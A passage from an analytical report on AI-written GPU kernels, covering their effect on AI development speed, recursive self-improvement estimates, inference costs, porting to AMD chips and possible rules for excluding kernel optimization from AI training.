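One way to judge a gain is to work out how long ordinary progress would take to deliver it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability. They use an estimate that it triples every year. On that assumption, a gain that multiplies efficiency by g is worth

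days of progress = 365 · ln g / ln 3

A gain of 1 percent is then worth about 3 days and a gain of 41 percent about 114 days. The tripling is uncertain. It comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect run from 1.5x a year for small models to 10x a year for the whole process of building a model. The faster progress is, the less time a given gain is worth:

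| Throughput gain | If efficiency grows 1.5x a year | 3x a year | 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 days | 3 days | 1.6 days |
| 8% | 69 days | 26 days | 12 days |
| 41% | 309 days | 114 days | 54 days |
| 93% | 592 days | 218 days | 104 days |

A faster kernel gets more compute out of each chip rather than reducing the compute a model needs, so it is closer to buying more chips. The comparison is still fairly good because the world's AI computing capacity has been growing at a similar rate, about 3.3x a year by an estimate that the same economists cite. At that rate, a 41 percent gain equals about 105 days of growth.

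The figure of 114 days overstates how much sooner a lab would release its next model, because labs get more compute at the same time as better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year and training compute grows 4x to 5x, the two together grow 12x to 15x a year. A one-time gain of 41 percent would then bring a given level of capability forward by 46 to 50 days, and a gain of 1 percent would bring it forward by less than a day and a half. Both estimates assume that the lab applies the gain to all of its training, and they would be smaller if it did not.

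### Cheaper runs and more experiments

Kernel work could speed up AI development by making training runs cheaper, letting researchers run more experiments on the same GPUs, saving engineers' time, and giving models skills that carry over to other AI research.

The best-supported benefit of faster kernels is cheaper training runs. Google uses its new tile sizes to train Gemini, and Cursor uses its kernel to train Composer on tens of thousands of GPUs. A lab with faster kernels can spend less on a training run, finish it sooner, or train a larger model on the same budget.

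But final training runs use a small share of a lab's compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final runs. The other 90 percent went to experiments, meaning training that didn't directly produce the weights of a released model. Studies of Chinese companies and of the open model family OLMo 3 found similar ratios. A 41 percent speedup applied only to final runs would have saved OpenAI 2.9 percent of its research and development compute. Applied to experiments as well, it would have saved 29 percent.

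Experiments may therefore be the more important route, but the evidence for them is indirect. None of these companies reports how many extra experiments its faster kernels made possible. One sign that Cursor had experiments in mind is that Sul and colleagues made their kernel deterministic, so that the same input always gives exactly the same output, partly for use in ablations. Ablations are experiments in which researchers change or remove one part of a system to see what difference it makes, and random variation between runs can hide a small effect.

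A kernel tuned for a production model may also be of little use in an experiment with new layers or sizes, as the slowdowns of Meta's convolution kernel suggest. An automated kernel writer could produce a decent kernel for each new idea, even if none of the kernels came close to the chip's limits.

Progress also grows less than proportionally with the number of experiments. As an illustration, if experimental compute makes up two-thirds of research spending and that share reflects how much it contributes, a 41 percent increase in experiments would raise total research effort by a factor of 1.41 to the power of two-thirds, or about 26 percent. The benefit would be larger if researchers were mostly waiting for GPUs, and smaller if they already had more results than they could interpret. Attempts to estimate how far researchers and compute can replace each other have so far been inconclusive.

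### Engineering time and transferable skill

Google's search for tile sizes took days, compared with weeks or months for engineers. In Cursor's account, which covers a wider range of work, Sul and colleagues say that AI now writes almost all of their kernels for single operations, and that agents can match the best existing kernels in one attempt if a person gives them the right design. The year before, the team needed a software framework to manage a kernel as large as this one, but this time a very small team wrote the kernel from scratch with agents' help. Sul and colleagues don't say how many hours the agents saved, and Cursor was recruiting more kernel engineers when it published the post.

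The effect of saved engineering time on development speed depends on what the engineers do next. If kernel work was holding up a new architecture, finishing the kernel weeks earlier shortens the project by the same amount. If the team was waiting for a training run to finish, the project may not finish any sooner.

Broader surveys of AI's effect on productivity cover all technical work, not just kernel optimization. Workers whom METR surveyed in 2026 put their productivity gain at 1.4x to 2x, and researchers at Anthropic estimated about 4x with Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues think the 4x figure is very likely too high. They also cite Anthropic's count of merged lines of code per engineer per day, which rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, though more code does not necessarily mean more progress.

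The fourth route, skill that carries over, has the least evidence. Kernel work involves measuring a program, forming a hypothesis about what slows it down and testing a change, all of which AI researchers do too. A model trained on kernels could plausibly get better at other research. Showing that would require comparing models trained with and without kernel tasks on problems such as designing experiments or choosing training data. None of the kernel-training results described so far includes such a comparison.

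There is some reason to expect limited transfer. The economists distinguish narrow abilities, which improve algorithms with easily measured results, from broad ones that matter to the wider economy. They expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, as with faster inference, and less with new architectures, which require expensive training runs to evaluate. System cards, the reports that developers publish with their models, show a similar pattern. Recent models generally do better on optimization problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but they seldom solve complex debugging problems.

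Models have also improved at work that is harder to measure. When Anthropic compared decisions made during AI research, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. The improvement could reflect transfer from coding and optimization, direct training on research, or larger models, but the figures don't show which.

### Hardware limits and new chips

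Clark expected the gains from AI-written kernels to compound from one model to the next. But if the chip and model design stay fixed, the gains soon shrink. Suppose a kernel takes up half of a 100-hour run. Doubling its speed saves 25 hours, doubling it again saves 12.5, and a third doubling saves 6.25. No matter how fast the kernel gets, the run never takes less than 50 hours, because the other half hasn't changed.

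Hardware also limits the gains, since a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Other parts of AI development have no comparable limit in sight. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. They expect AI to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates while AI improves one component and then stalls when another becomes the bottleneck.

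Small details can still substantially slow a kernel that is near the performance limit. Hazy Research's *ThunderKittens 2.0* (2026) reports that a few unnecessarily strict memory fences (instructions that make the GPU wait until earlier writes are visible to other threads) reduced one large kernel's performance by more than 10 percent. An AI system that checked every fence could recover such losses, but each fix would be a one-time gain.

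Kernels have to be optimized again as new chips and architectures arrive. Cursor's first rewrite sped up the computation in its MoE layer, and communication between GPUs then became the limiting factor. Later, the company moved to NVIDIA's GB300 racks, whose built-in CPUs were slow compared with the GPUs. Sul and colleagues had to redesign the layer because GPUs were often waiting for the CPU to finish jobs such as logging, which hadn't been a problem on machines with Intel CPUs.

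Such gains don't compound from one chip generation to the next. If untuned code uses 50 percent of every new chip's capacity and tuned code uses 80 percent, tuning gives a 1.6x speedup on each chip, but only because efficiency falls back to 50 percent each time the chip changes. After three generations, the lab is still 1.6 times as fast as it would have been with untuned code, not 4.1 times (1.6 cubed), and the rest of the improvement comes from the chips.

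AI could still shorten each of these cycles. A lab that obtained a 41 percent gain three months earlier could use those three months to do training that would otherwise have taken about 4.2 months. The advantage lasts only until human engineers would have achieved the same gain.

### The wider feedback loop

Kernels are only one part of AI research, so a feedback loop could be strong overall even if the kernel part soon levelled off. The best-known model of such a loop comes from *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought. It considers what would happen if AI could do all the work of AI researchers while the supply of chips stayed fixed.

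Eth and Davidson argue that whether AI progress could keep accelerating after full automation depends on how fast AI software improves compared with how fast the research effort behind it has had to grow. If software improves faster, each generation of AI researchers can more than make up for the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Eth and Davidson draw on several fields, including image recognition, where the compute needed for a given result fell to one-eighteenth between 2012 and 2017. They conclude that software probably does improve faster, so progress could keep accelerating.

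Eth and Davidson consider two obstacles to a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI development: a shortage of compute for experiments and the months it takes to train each new model. Faster kernels would ease both. Eth and Davidson argue that efficiency gains in general could keep shortening experiments and training runs as the loop continued. Faster kernels can provide only part of these gains before they reach the hardware's limits, so the rest would have to come from better training methods and architectures.

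Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop already sustains itself before full automation. By a self-sustaining acceleration they mean that progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. In their model, this happens if

return to research · effect of capability on research · effect of efficiency on capability > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On this index, multiplying training compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points. For the condition to hold, each additional point must raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

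They estimate that each point actually raises productivity by about 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's researchers estimated, each point multiplied it by an average of 1.09, the sixteenth root of 4. The loop therefore falls short even using the fourfold estimate, which is probably too high.

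The same numbers give a rough estimate of the effects of a large kernel gain. If a lab achieved Cursor's 41 percent gain across all its training, that would be worth 2.2 points on the index and make research about 21 percent more productive. Given enough time, the extra research would raise efficiency by another 21 percent, which would lead to further gains of 11 percent, 6 percent, and so on. The total would approach a limit of 2.2x, or about 1.6x if AI had raised productivity by 2x instead of 4x.

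The result depends heavily on its inputs. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the nine economists describe the calibration as a very loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The effect per point is also probably rising, since a step between two recent models helps researchers far more than one between two early models did. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

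Economic growth could also strengthen the loop, because better technology raises output and the extra output can pay for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to explosive growth within six years. Faster inference kernels would contribute by lowering the cost of serving customers, though the simulation doesn't estimate by how much.

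Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, by contrast, predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential, because adding agents and compute to a problem also adds repetition and waste. Meta's kernel searches on basic operations fit this view, since 40 further steps improved the first drafts only a little.

Evidence from inside a leading lab does not yet show a dramatic acceleration. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, reports no sustained doubling of the company's pace of development due to AI and describes the model as far from able to replace research scientists and engineers. METR (2026) examined whether AI had already dramatically accelerated research at Anthropic, or would do so once staff used the new model. METR's five test tasks included a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments. Anthropic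 describes the external test results as consistent with its own finding. METR was unpaid and approved the final text of its summary, but Anthropic had the chance to edit it.

The finding rules out a sustained doubling but not a smaller acceleration, and it doesn't separate kernel work from AI's other work at the company. It also doesn't necessarily conflict with the fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers reported for an earlier model. If AI made two-thirds of the work four times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go exactly twice as fast. If AI sped up a smaller share by the same factor, the overall pace would less than double.

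## Who else needs fast kernels

Companies that only run finished models benefit from faster kernels as directly as companies that train new ones. So do chip makers that compete with NVIDIA and scientists who run simulations on GPUs. Excluding kernel optimization from AI training would affect all of them, and the harm would depend on how well they could manage with other tools.

### Cheaper and faster inference

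A GPU costs about the same per hour however much it produces, so higher throughput makes each token cheaper. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI hardware, gives a formula in *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference*:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of a GPU / (3,600 · tokens per second per GPU / 1,000,000)

It estimates that AMD's MI355X costs $1.48 an hour to own and run. vLLM is a widely used open-source inference engine, the software that runs models for customers. Its *Following the Bottleneck* (2026) reports that output from the open model MiniMax-M3 on that chip rose from 109.1 to 342.4 tokens per second per GPU at 32 simultaneous requests. At $1.48 an hour, the hardware cost of a million output tokens fell from $3.77 to $1.20. The gain reflects all the changes to the engine, not just faster kernels.

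In September 2026, the data and AI company Databricks described Proteus, a system whose agents write separate kernels for different input sizes. In a language model's matrix multiplications, the model fixes one dimension, but another depends on how many tokens arrive, so a single general kernel is a compromise. Li, Khudia and Jin report in *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* that individual kernels for Qwen 3.5 122B ran 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as vLLM's best. These are the company's own figures, and the one kernel the paper describes in detail had a smaller speedup, 1.6x at its best input size.

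Making one kernel much faster may barely speed up the whole system. SemiAnalysis describes a new kernel that chooses experts in a mixture-of-experts model and runs 1.31 to 6.29 times as fast as the old one. Total throughput rose by 1.9 percent, which implies that the old kernel took about 2 to 8 percent of the running time.

Together AI, which sells inference, claims much larger gains for whole models. According to Cross (2026), in *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI*, the company launched Together Compiler on 4 November 2026. Its agents test hundreds of candidate kernels per run, and an engineer must approve each change before customers use it. Based on its own tests, the company claims up to 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU on the MI355X, but nobody has published an independent check.

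Together AI's *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them* reports a smaller speedup, 28 percent, but it is more informative because the baseline is expert code. The agents' kernels run Llama 3.2 1B at 2,118 tokens per second on a B200, one of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The company's hand-written megakernel, a single kernel for the model's entire forward pass, reached 1,649. These are again the company's own measurements, and the model is very small.

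Some customers need speed more than low cost. Together AI describes a voice-agent company whose system took 281 milliseconds to produce its first 64 tokens. Delays above about 100 milliseconds disrupt a conversation. Adding GPUs would let the system handle more callers but wouldn't shorten each caller's wait.

### Moving software to other chips

Meta uses chips from several makers partly so that it can buy whichever is cheapest. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, October 2026), a paper from Meta and AMD, describes moving the training of Meta's recommendation models to AMD's MI350X.

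Automatic tools can translate CUDA into HIP, AMD's equivalent, but the translated kernels may be slow. NVIDIA's threads run in groups of 32 and AMD's in groups of 64. The MI350X also consists of eight smaller dies with separate caches. This slows atomic operations, which let many threads update the same number without overwriting each other's changes, because the dies have to coordinate the updates.

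One of Meta's kernels checks row numbers before looking them up in a table, and counts the invalid ones. In the original version, every thread that found an invalid number updated the same global counter. In the new version, the 1,024 threads in a block add their counts pairwise in shared memory over ten rounds, and the block then updates the global counter once. With 10 percent of the numbers invalid, running time fell from 9.0 to 2.1 milliseconds.

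Meta's engineers turned such remedies into written instructions for AI agents built on KernelEvolve, the company's search system. An agent found the same problem in the backward pass of an attention kernel and rewrote it, cutting its running time from 32 to 14 milliseconds. This raised the whole model's training throughput by 25 percent. Zhang and colleagues report a success rate above 80 percent on dozens of kernels and say the agents reduced development time about tenfold.

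Ten production models averaged 101 percent of their throughput on the same number of NVIDIA B200s, with a range of 82 to 130 percent. But Meta caps its B200s at 750 watts, down from the standard 1,000, so it can cool them with air. The result therefore applies to Meta's data centres rather than to the two chips in general.

Kernels also account for only part of the improvement. One model ran 1.5 times as fast as its direct port. Larger batches and other changes that used the AMD chip's bigger memory contributed a factor of 1.26, which leaves a factor of about 1.19 for the kernels.

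Language models have less public code to learn from for AMD GPUs than for Nvidia's. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs* reports that leading models write fluent CUDA but may invent functions that HIP doesn't have. The lab had agents create 500 tasks with working HIP kernels, then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on them, first by imitation and then by RL. Each stage raised the shares of kernels that compiled and that were correct, but beating PyTorch's speed by a meaningful margin remained difficult.

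Excluding kernel optimization from training would probably hurt AMD's users more than NVIDIA's, because a model could still pick up some CUDA from ordinary code and manuals but would find much less of AMD's HIP there. Meta can make up for this with private documentation and instructions from its own experts, as it did for its MTIA chip, but a smaller company may have neither.

AMD's chips can need a lot of software work to run new models well. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* reports 20.4 tokens per second per GPU on the day after the model's release in April 2026, and 2,256 tokens per second less than four weeks later. The changes included new attention kernels and a more compact number format for the weights. The initial version barely worked, so the 110-fold gain reflects how much software was missing more than anyone's skill at optimization. Throughput for another model,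 Kimi K2.5, rose 7.7x in 25 days but still reached only about 67 percent of a B200's, according to SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference*.

### Compiler tuning and scientific computing

NVIDIA's compiler normally applies the same rules to every kernel when it decides which values to keep in registers and how to order instructions. CompileIQ, released with CUDA 13.3, instead searches for better settings for one kernel at a time. NVIDIA says that Meta gained up to 15 percent on some kernels, a figure from a conference talk. CompileIQ needs no language model, so excluding kernel optimization from AI training would not affect it.

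Scientists use GPUs for far more than neural networks. *High Performance Computing on Graphics Processing Units*, an online index of research, has sections for biology, chemistry, physics, and the earth and space sciences. Many of these programs, like neural networks, are limited by memory traffic, so fusion and tiling help them too.

Figures for AI-written scientific kernels are harder to find. Schrödinger's fourfold gain with AlphaEvolve, reported in May 2026, was for neural networks that stand in for physics calculations, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory gave no speed-up figure for its kernels. Scientists clearly need fast kernels, but there is little evidence yet of how much science would lose if kernel optimization were excluded from AI training.

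### Code shared by training and inference

By NVIDIA's estimate, matrix multiplication makes up about 70 percent of the arithmetic in language-model inference and attention another 25 percent. Training runs both operations in its forward pass, and its backward pass needs more matrix multiplication. If a layer multiplies its input X by its weights W, and G is the gradient that arrives from the next layer, the two extra products are

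gradient for the weights = Xᵀ · G

gradient for the input = G · Wᵀ

The symbol ᵀ means that a matrix's rows and columns are swapped. A better general-purpose multiplication kernel can speed up all three products, although each may need its own tile size. In AMD's *Optimizing GEMM + Activation on CDNA4 with TLX*, fusing a multiplication with the step that follows it avoids moving about 88 megabytes. The operation recurs in every layer and training step, so the savings add up.

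Attention kernels are harder to share because the backward pass needs a separate one. When Meta tuned one of its attention kernels for AMD, using smaller matrix instructions sped up the forward pass but slowed the backward pass.

| Work on the GPU | Serving customers | Pretraining | RL training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward matrix multiplication | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forward attention over a whole text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
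| Attention for one new token at a time | Yes | No | Yes |
| Backward passes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Optimizer steps | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient exchange between GPUs | No | Yes | Yes |

The optimizer is the code that turns gradients into new weights. Meta uses one called Shampoo, which periodically computes the fourth roots of large matrices. AMD's engineers had to improve a math library to make this fast enough. That work doesn't help with serving models to customers.

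Gradient exchange also happens only in training, but it uses communication routines that inference needs when a model is spread across several GPUs. AMD's communication library began at half the speed of NVIDIA's and is now within 10 to 15 percent of it.

Even kernels used only for training have ordinary commercial users. Meta trains many separate recommendation models, and most of the training jobs use 64 GPUs or fewer. A restriction on backward passes would affect these jobs as well as the largest language-model runs.

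### Inference inside RL training

Much of RL training is inference, because the model has to generate the attempts. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports that generation takes 65 to 72 percent of each training step. The researchers sped it up with speculative decoding, in which a faster method drafts several tokens and the full model checks them together. In one experiment, generation fell from 100.0 to 56.6 seconds per step, which made generation 1.77 times as fast and the whole step 1.41 times as fast. Speculative decoding is a decoding method, not a kernel, but a kernel that cut generation time by the same amount would shorten the step equally.

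Other measurements vary widely. In *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), generation took at least half of the training time for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier results of roughly 70 percent, 85 percent and, for tasks with long outputs, over 90 percent.

The length of the answers explains much of the difference. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes training two models with RL in two stages. In the short first stage, generation took 37 percent of the time for the smaller model and 23 percent for the larger. In the second stage, as the models' reasoning grew longer, the shares rose to 81 and 87 percent. RL used 1,697 GPU-hours in successful runs, compared with 327 for the project's other training stages combined. But the project started from models that others had pretrained, so inference would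 make up a smaller share of the total for a developer that also does its own pretraining.

Training software such as verl uses a dedicated inference engine for generation, as *NgramRL* (2026) explains. A kernel added to the engine for customers can therefore also speed up RL training. Suppose generation takes 70 percent of a training step and matrix multiplication takes 65 percent of generation time, which is about its share in the earlier timings of Qwen2.5-32B. Making that multiplication 1.2 times as fast in the inference engine alone would shorten the step by about 7.6 percent.

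Not every inference kernel will help this much. The inference engine and the training code have to compute matching probabilities for each token, so a kernel that rounds differently can cause problems. Long answers also delay the whole training step. In a test with Qwen2.5-7B in *EfficientRollout* (2026), 99 percent of the answers were finished within about 30 seconds, but the last answer took about 88. The GPUs spent about two-thirds of that time on the last 1 percent of answers. A kernel made for a fast voice assistant might speed up those answers a great deal, while one tuned for large batches of customer requests would do little. The overlap between training and inference kernels will complicate any rule meant to restrict only training.

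### What could replace a general model

Expert-written libraries are already hard to beat for the most common operations. Together AI reports that FlashAttention-4 is 1.3 times as fast as NVIDIA's cuDNN library and 2.7 times as fast as Triton. A few experts can write such a kernel once for thousands of companies to use.

The libraries help less with unusual models and chips. SyFI (2026), a research group at the University of Washington, used agents to build complete inference systems for particular models, chips and workloads. Their system only matched the open-source engines vLLM and SGLang on a heavily optimized, mainstream set-up, but the group reported speed-ups of 1.69x to 6.27x elsewhere. A company with a mainstream set-up could therefore do without a kernel-writing model and lose little, while one with an unusual set-up would lose more.

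Compilers cover more operations than libraries but don't always produce the fastest kernels. PyTorch's developers tested their own KernelAgent, a different system from METR's, on the 100 single operations in KernelBench's first level. Its kernels averaged 1.56 times the speed of torch.compile's and were faster on 65 of the tasks. Meta's engineers also improved the compiler for AMD GPUs, speeding up several types of kernel by 3.5 to 11.7 percent. On a small transformer, the compiled kernels still ran 30 percent slower on AMD's GPU than on Nvidia's B200.

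Narrow tuners can do very well on regular operations. Meta's recommendation models use thousands of different matrix shapes, far too many to tune one by one. Origami, the tool that Zhang and colleagues describe, predicts the running time of each possible tile size with a formula. In simplified form, it is

running time = rounds of tiles · time per tile

The time per tile depends mainly on whichever takes longer, loading the data or doing the arithmetic. The number of rounds depends on how many tiles the chip can process at once. With 256 computing units, 256 tiles need one round and 257 need two, so using slightly larger tiles, and therefore fewer of them, can be much faster overall. Origami compares all the options in microseconds and reaches 93 percent of the performance found by exhaustive testing.

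A tuner like this works because matrix multiplication follows a predictable pattern. Neither this kind of tuner nor CompileIQ can invent a new way to fuse operations or replace a slow use of atomics. Meta's agents can apply an expert's idea to dozens of different kernels, the part of the work hardest to replace with a library or a tuner. Compiler engineers could turn some of those ideas into automatic rules, but only after someone had discovered them and worked out when they were safe.

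### A rough estimate of the cost of exclusion

Exclusion would not take existing kernels away. Its main cost would be delay, since engineers would need longer to produce new ones. If a new kernel would raise throughput by a factor of g, but arrives d weeks late for a model that stays in service for L weeks, the extra GPU cost is

extra cost = (g − 1) · d / L

This is relative to the cost of running the model with the faster kernel from the start. The table assumes that a model stays in service for 26 weeks. It uses delays in the range of Meta's estimate that an expert needs two to eight weeks to optimize one kernel for one type of chip:

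| Example | Throughput gain | Delay | Extra GPU cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small part of an already tuned system | 1.9% | 2 weeks | 0.15% |
| Important attention kernel on a new chip | 25% | 4 weeks | 3.8% |
| Model with many unusual operations | 60% | 8 weeks | 18% |
| The same model, with no expert available | 60% | 26 weeks | 60% |

The gains come from SemiAnalysis's test and from Meta's experience with AMD and Meta's advertising model Andromeda, so they illustrate a range rather than an average. The estimates are also probably too high for most users, because they assume a model without kernel training would give no useful help. Such a model could still search for kernels, follow an expert's instructions and read the chip's manual.

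Delays to open-source software would affect many companies. A provider that generated a trillion tokens a month at vLLM's original speed for MiniMax-M3 would pay about $2.6 million more each month than at the improved speed. Everyone who uses vLLM on those chips gets the same improvement, so a small expert team with good tools could prevent much of the loss. Such a team could do less for a company's private kernels or for a laboratory whose simulation code nobody else runs.

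## Where a line around kernel work could be drawn

To spare these users, a restriction would have to apply only to kernel work that speeds up the development of more capable AI. Regulators or developers could sort kernel work by what the kernel computes, which chip it runs on, how many chips work together, who wants it and why, or what kind of system writes it.

### Five rules and six cases

Worded strictly enough to apply to a particular request, the rules are:

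- **Operation.** Restrict kernels for operations that training needs and inference does not: backward passes, optimizer steps and gradient exchange.
- **Hardware.** Restrict kernels written for data-centre chips, such as NVIDIA's B200 or AMD's MI350X, and allow kernels for consumer chips.
- **Scale.** Restrict code that coordinates more than 256 chips on one job. The number is only an example.
- **User or purpose.** Restrict kernel work meant for developing a frontier language model, one about as capable as the best in existence.
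- **Kind of system.** Restrict kernel writing by general AI agents, and allow narrow tuners that can only choose settings for an existing kernel.

These invented cases resemble real work from earlier sections. A general AI agent writes the code in all of them.

1. A company that serves an open model to customers wants a faster forward attention kernel for its B200s.
2. A frontier lab wants a fused kernel for the backward pass of a mixture-of-experts layer. Each copy runs on one GPU, and the training run uses 4,000 GPUs.
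3. A shopping site is moving the training of its recommendation models from NVIDIA's chips to AMD's MI350X. Each job uses 64 GPUs.
4. A weather service wants faster kernels for its forecasting model, which runs on 1,000 data-centre GPUs in a supercomputer.
5. The developers of an open-source compiler want a new pass, a step that automatically rewrites programs, to fuse more operations in any PyTorch model.
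6. A safety group is training a model with one billion parameters on eight rented H100s to study how models learn to deceive. It wants a faster backward pass.

A good rule would restrict the frontier lab's kernel and allow the AMD port, the weather model and the safety group's work. It isn't obvious whether the rule should restrict the attention kernel and the compiler pass, because both ordinary companies and frontier labs would use them.

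| Case | Aim | Operation | Hardware | Scale | User or purpose | Kind of system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention forward kernel | Unclear | Allows | Restricts | Allows | Allows | Restricts |
| Fused training kernel | Restrict | Restricts | Restricts | Allows (wrong) | Restricts | Restricts |
| Port to AMD | Allow | Restricts (wrong) | Restricts (wrong) | Allows | Allows | Restricts (wrong) |
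| Weather model | Allow | Allows | Restricts (wrong) | Restricts (wrong) | Allows | Restricts (wrong) |
| Compiler pass | Unclear | Allows | Unclear | Allows | Allows | Restricts |
| Safety group's small model | Allow | Restricts (wrong) | Restricts (wrong) | Allows | Allows | Restricts (wrong) |

Only the purpose rule gets all four clear cases right, but it is the hardest to apply because it depends on facts that don't appear in the code.

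### Why the rules fail

The operation rule covers the frontier lab's kernel, but it also covers the shopping site's and the safety group's, because every neural network needs a backward pass to learn, regardless of how capable it is.

The same rule leaves much of frontier training unrestricted. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, the forward pass makes up about a third of the computing time in pretraining, and the rule allows anyone to speed it up. The unrestricted share is larger in RL training. If generating answers takes 70 percent of a step and the remaining 30 percent splits the same way, the rule would cover only 20 percent of the step. Counting optimizer steps and communication would raise that 20 percent somewhat.

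Even the weather model is a less clear case than it appears in the table. Some weather services run a simplified version of their model backwards in time to work out how to correct its starting conditions. This uses the same mathematics as a neural network's backward pass, so the rule would have to specify that it covers only neural networks.

The hardware rule is easy to check, because a developer has to tell the compiler which chip to target. But nearly everyone who needs a very fast kernel uses data-centre chips, so the rule restricts the weather service as much as the frontier lab. If the safety group bought gaming cards instead of renting H100s, the rule would allow its project even though the research hadn't changed. It is unclear how the rule applies to the compiler pass, because one pass can serve both kinds of chip. A Triton kernel developed on a consumer chip can also run on a data-centre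 chip, although it may need retuning.

Scale is hard to use as a line around kernel work because it describes a job rather than a kernel, though it seems a natural way to single out frontier training. The frontier lab's kernel runs on one GPU at a time, and the lab uses 4,000 copies. Cursor's Mixture-of-Kittens kernel is a real example. It coordinates 72 linked GPUs, which is below the limit of 256, but Cursor used it in a training run on 512.

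Counting the chips in the whole job would fix this, and limiting the rule to neural networks would exempt the weather service. The combined rule would restrict kernels for any neural-network training job on more than 256 chips, and it would classify all four clear cases correctly. However, the engineer or AI agent writing a kernel may not know how large the job will be, and the same code can serve an eight-GPU experiment and a 4,000-GPU run. The data centre operator does know, but a rule applied by the operator would be a limit on large training runs, and anyone could still write the kernel, publish it and use it on smaller jobs.

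The purpose rule is hard to apply to companies that do several things. Meta trains both recommendation models and language models, so a rule based on the user would restrict its AMD port, while a rule based on the purpose would allow it. Purposes can also change after the code is written. A frontier lab can train with an attention kernel that an inference company published for its own customers, and the lab benefits from the compiler pass as soon as it updates PyTorch.

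The rule about the kind of system restricts all six cases because a general agent writes the code in each. The rule's effect would depend on how much a narrow tuner could do instead. Origami, AMD's own tool, can choose tile sizes for the shopping site's port, but it can't replace a slow use of atomic operations. Some systems fall between the two categories. AlphaEvolve uses general language models, but its result for Gemini was a short function that picks tile sizes, which is a narrow tuner's job. A general agent writes the compiler pass once, and the pass then works as a narrow tool.

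### What a training task reveals

A developer would have to decide which kernel tasks to exclude from training before the model has any users, so it could not base the decision on who will ask for a kernel or why. A training task in KernelBench's format specifies the operation the kernel must perform, and the environment determines the chip, but the developer cannot tell from the task whether the model will later write that kernel for a frontier lab or a hospital.

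The purpose rule therefore works only as a restriction on use. A developer could apply the operation rule to a training mix, but it would remove few of the tasks that matter. KernelBench checks the output of a forward pass, so nearly all of its tasks would stay. A model that learned matrix multiplication from them would already be able to do most of what a backward pass requires, which is largely two more matrix multiplications.

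Excluding all kernel tasks from training is closest to the rule about the kind of system. General models would learn less about kernels, while tuners such as CompileIQ and Origami would keep working. A developer could also train a separate specialist model on kernels and control who used it. The purpose rule would then be possible again, but somebody would have to check each user.

### Proposals to restrict AI research

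Two groups concerned about superhuman AI have proposed much broader restrictions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the race towards such systems, published a draft international agreement in 2025. The draft limits large training runs and restricts research on algorithms and hardware that would bring superhuman AI closer, including research that makes AI development more efficient.

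This approach sorts work by its effect. The frontier lab's kernel clearly makes AI development more efficient, and so do the attention kernel and the compiler pass. The weather model's kernels do not, unless someone adapts them. The AMD port is harder to classify. Faster recommendation models don't bring superhuman AI closer, but moving software to AMD's chips increases the supply of hardware a lab could train on. Somebody would have to decide how large an effect triggers the restriction before anyone had measured it.

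ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes a ban on AIs improving AIs in its 2024 plan *A Narrow Path*. On a plain reading, the ban would apply only when an AI does the work and the work improves AI. It would still allow human engineers to write kernels for a frontier lab and AI agents to write them for a weather service.

Whether such a ban would cover kernels depends on the meaning of "improving". A faster kernel normally leaves a model's answers unchanged, apart from rounding. AlphaEvolve, for example, shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent without changing what Gemini learned. If only a more capable model counts as an improvement, AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini would be legal, although Google could spend the savings on a more capable model. If cheaper training also counts, the ban would cover that work, but it would also cover agents that speed up a shopping site's recommendations or a safety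 group's small model, because those are AI systems too.

The line also depends on how AI is defined. A ban that covered CompileIQ, which uses no language model, would extend to ordinary compiler engineering, while a ban that excluded it would still let frontier labs automate some kernel optimization.

### Anthropic's restriction on Claude Fable 5

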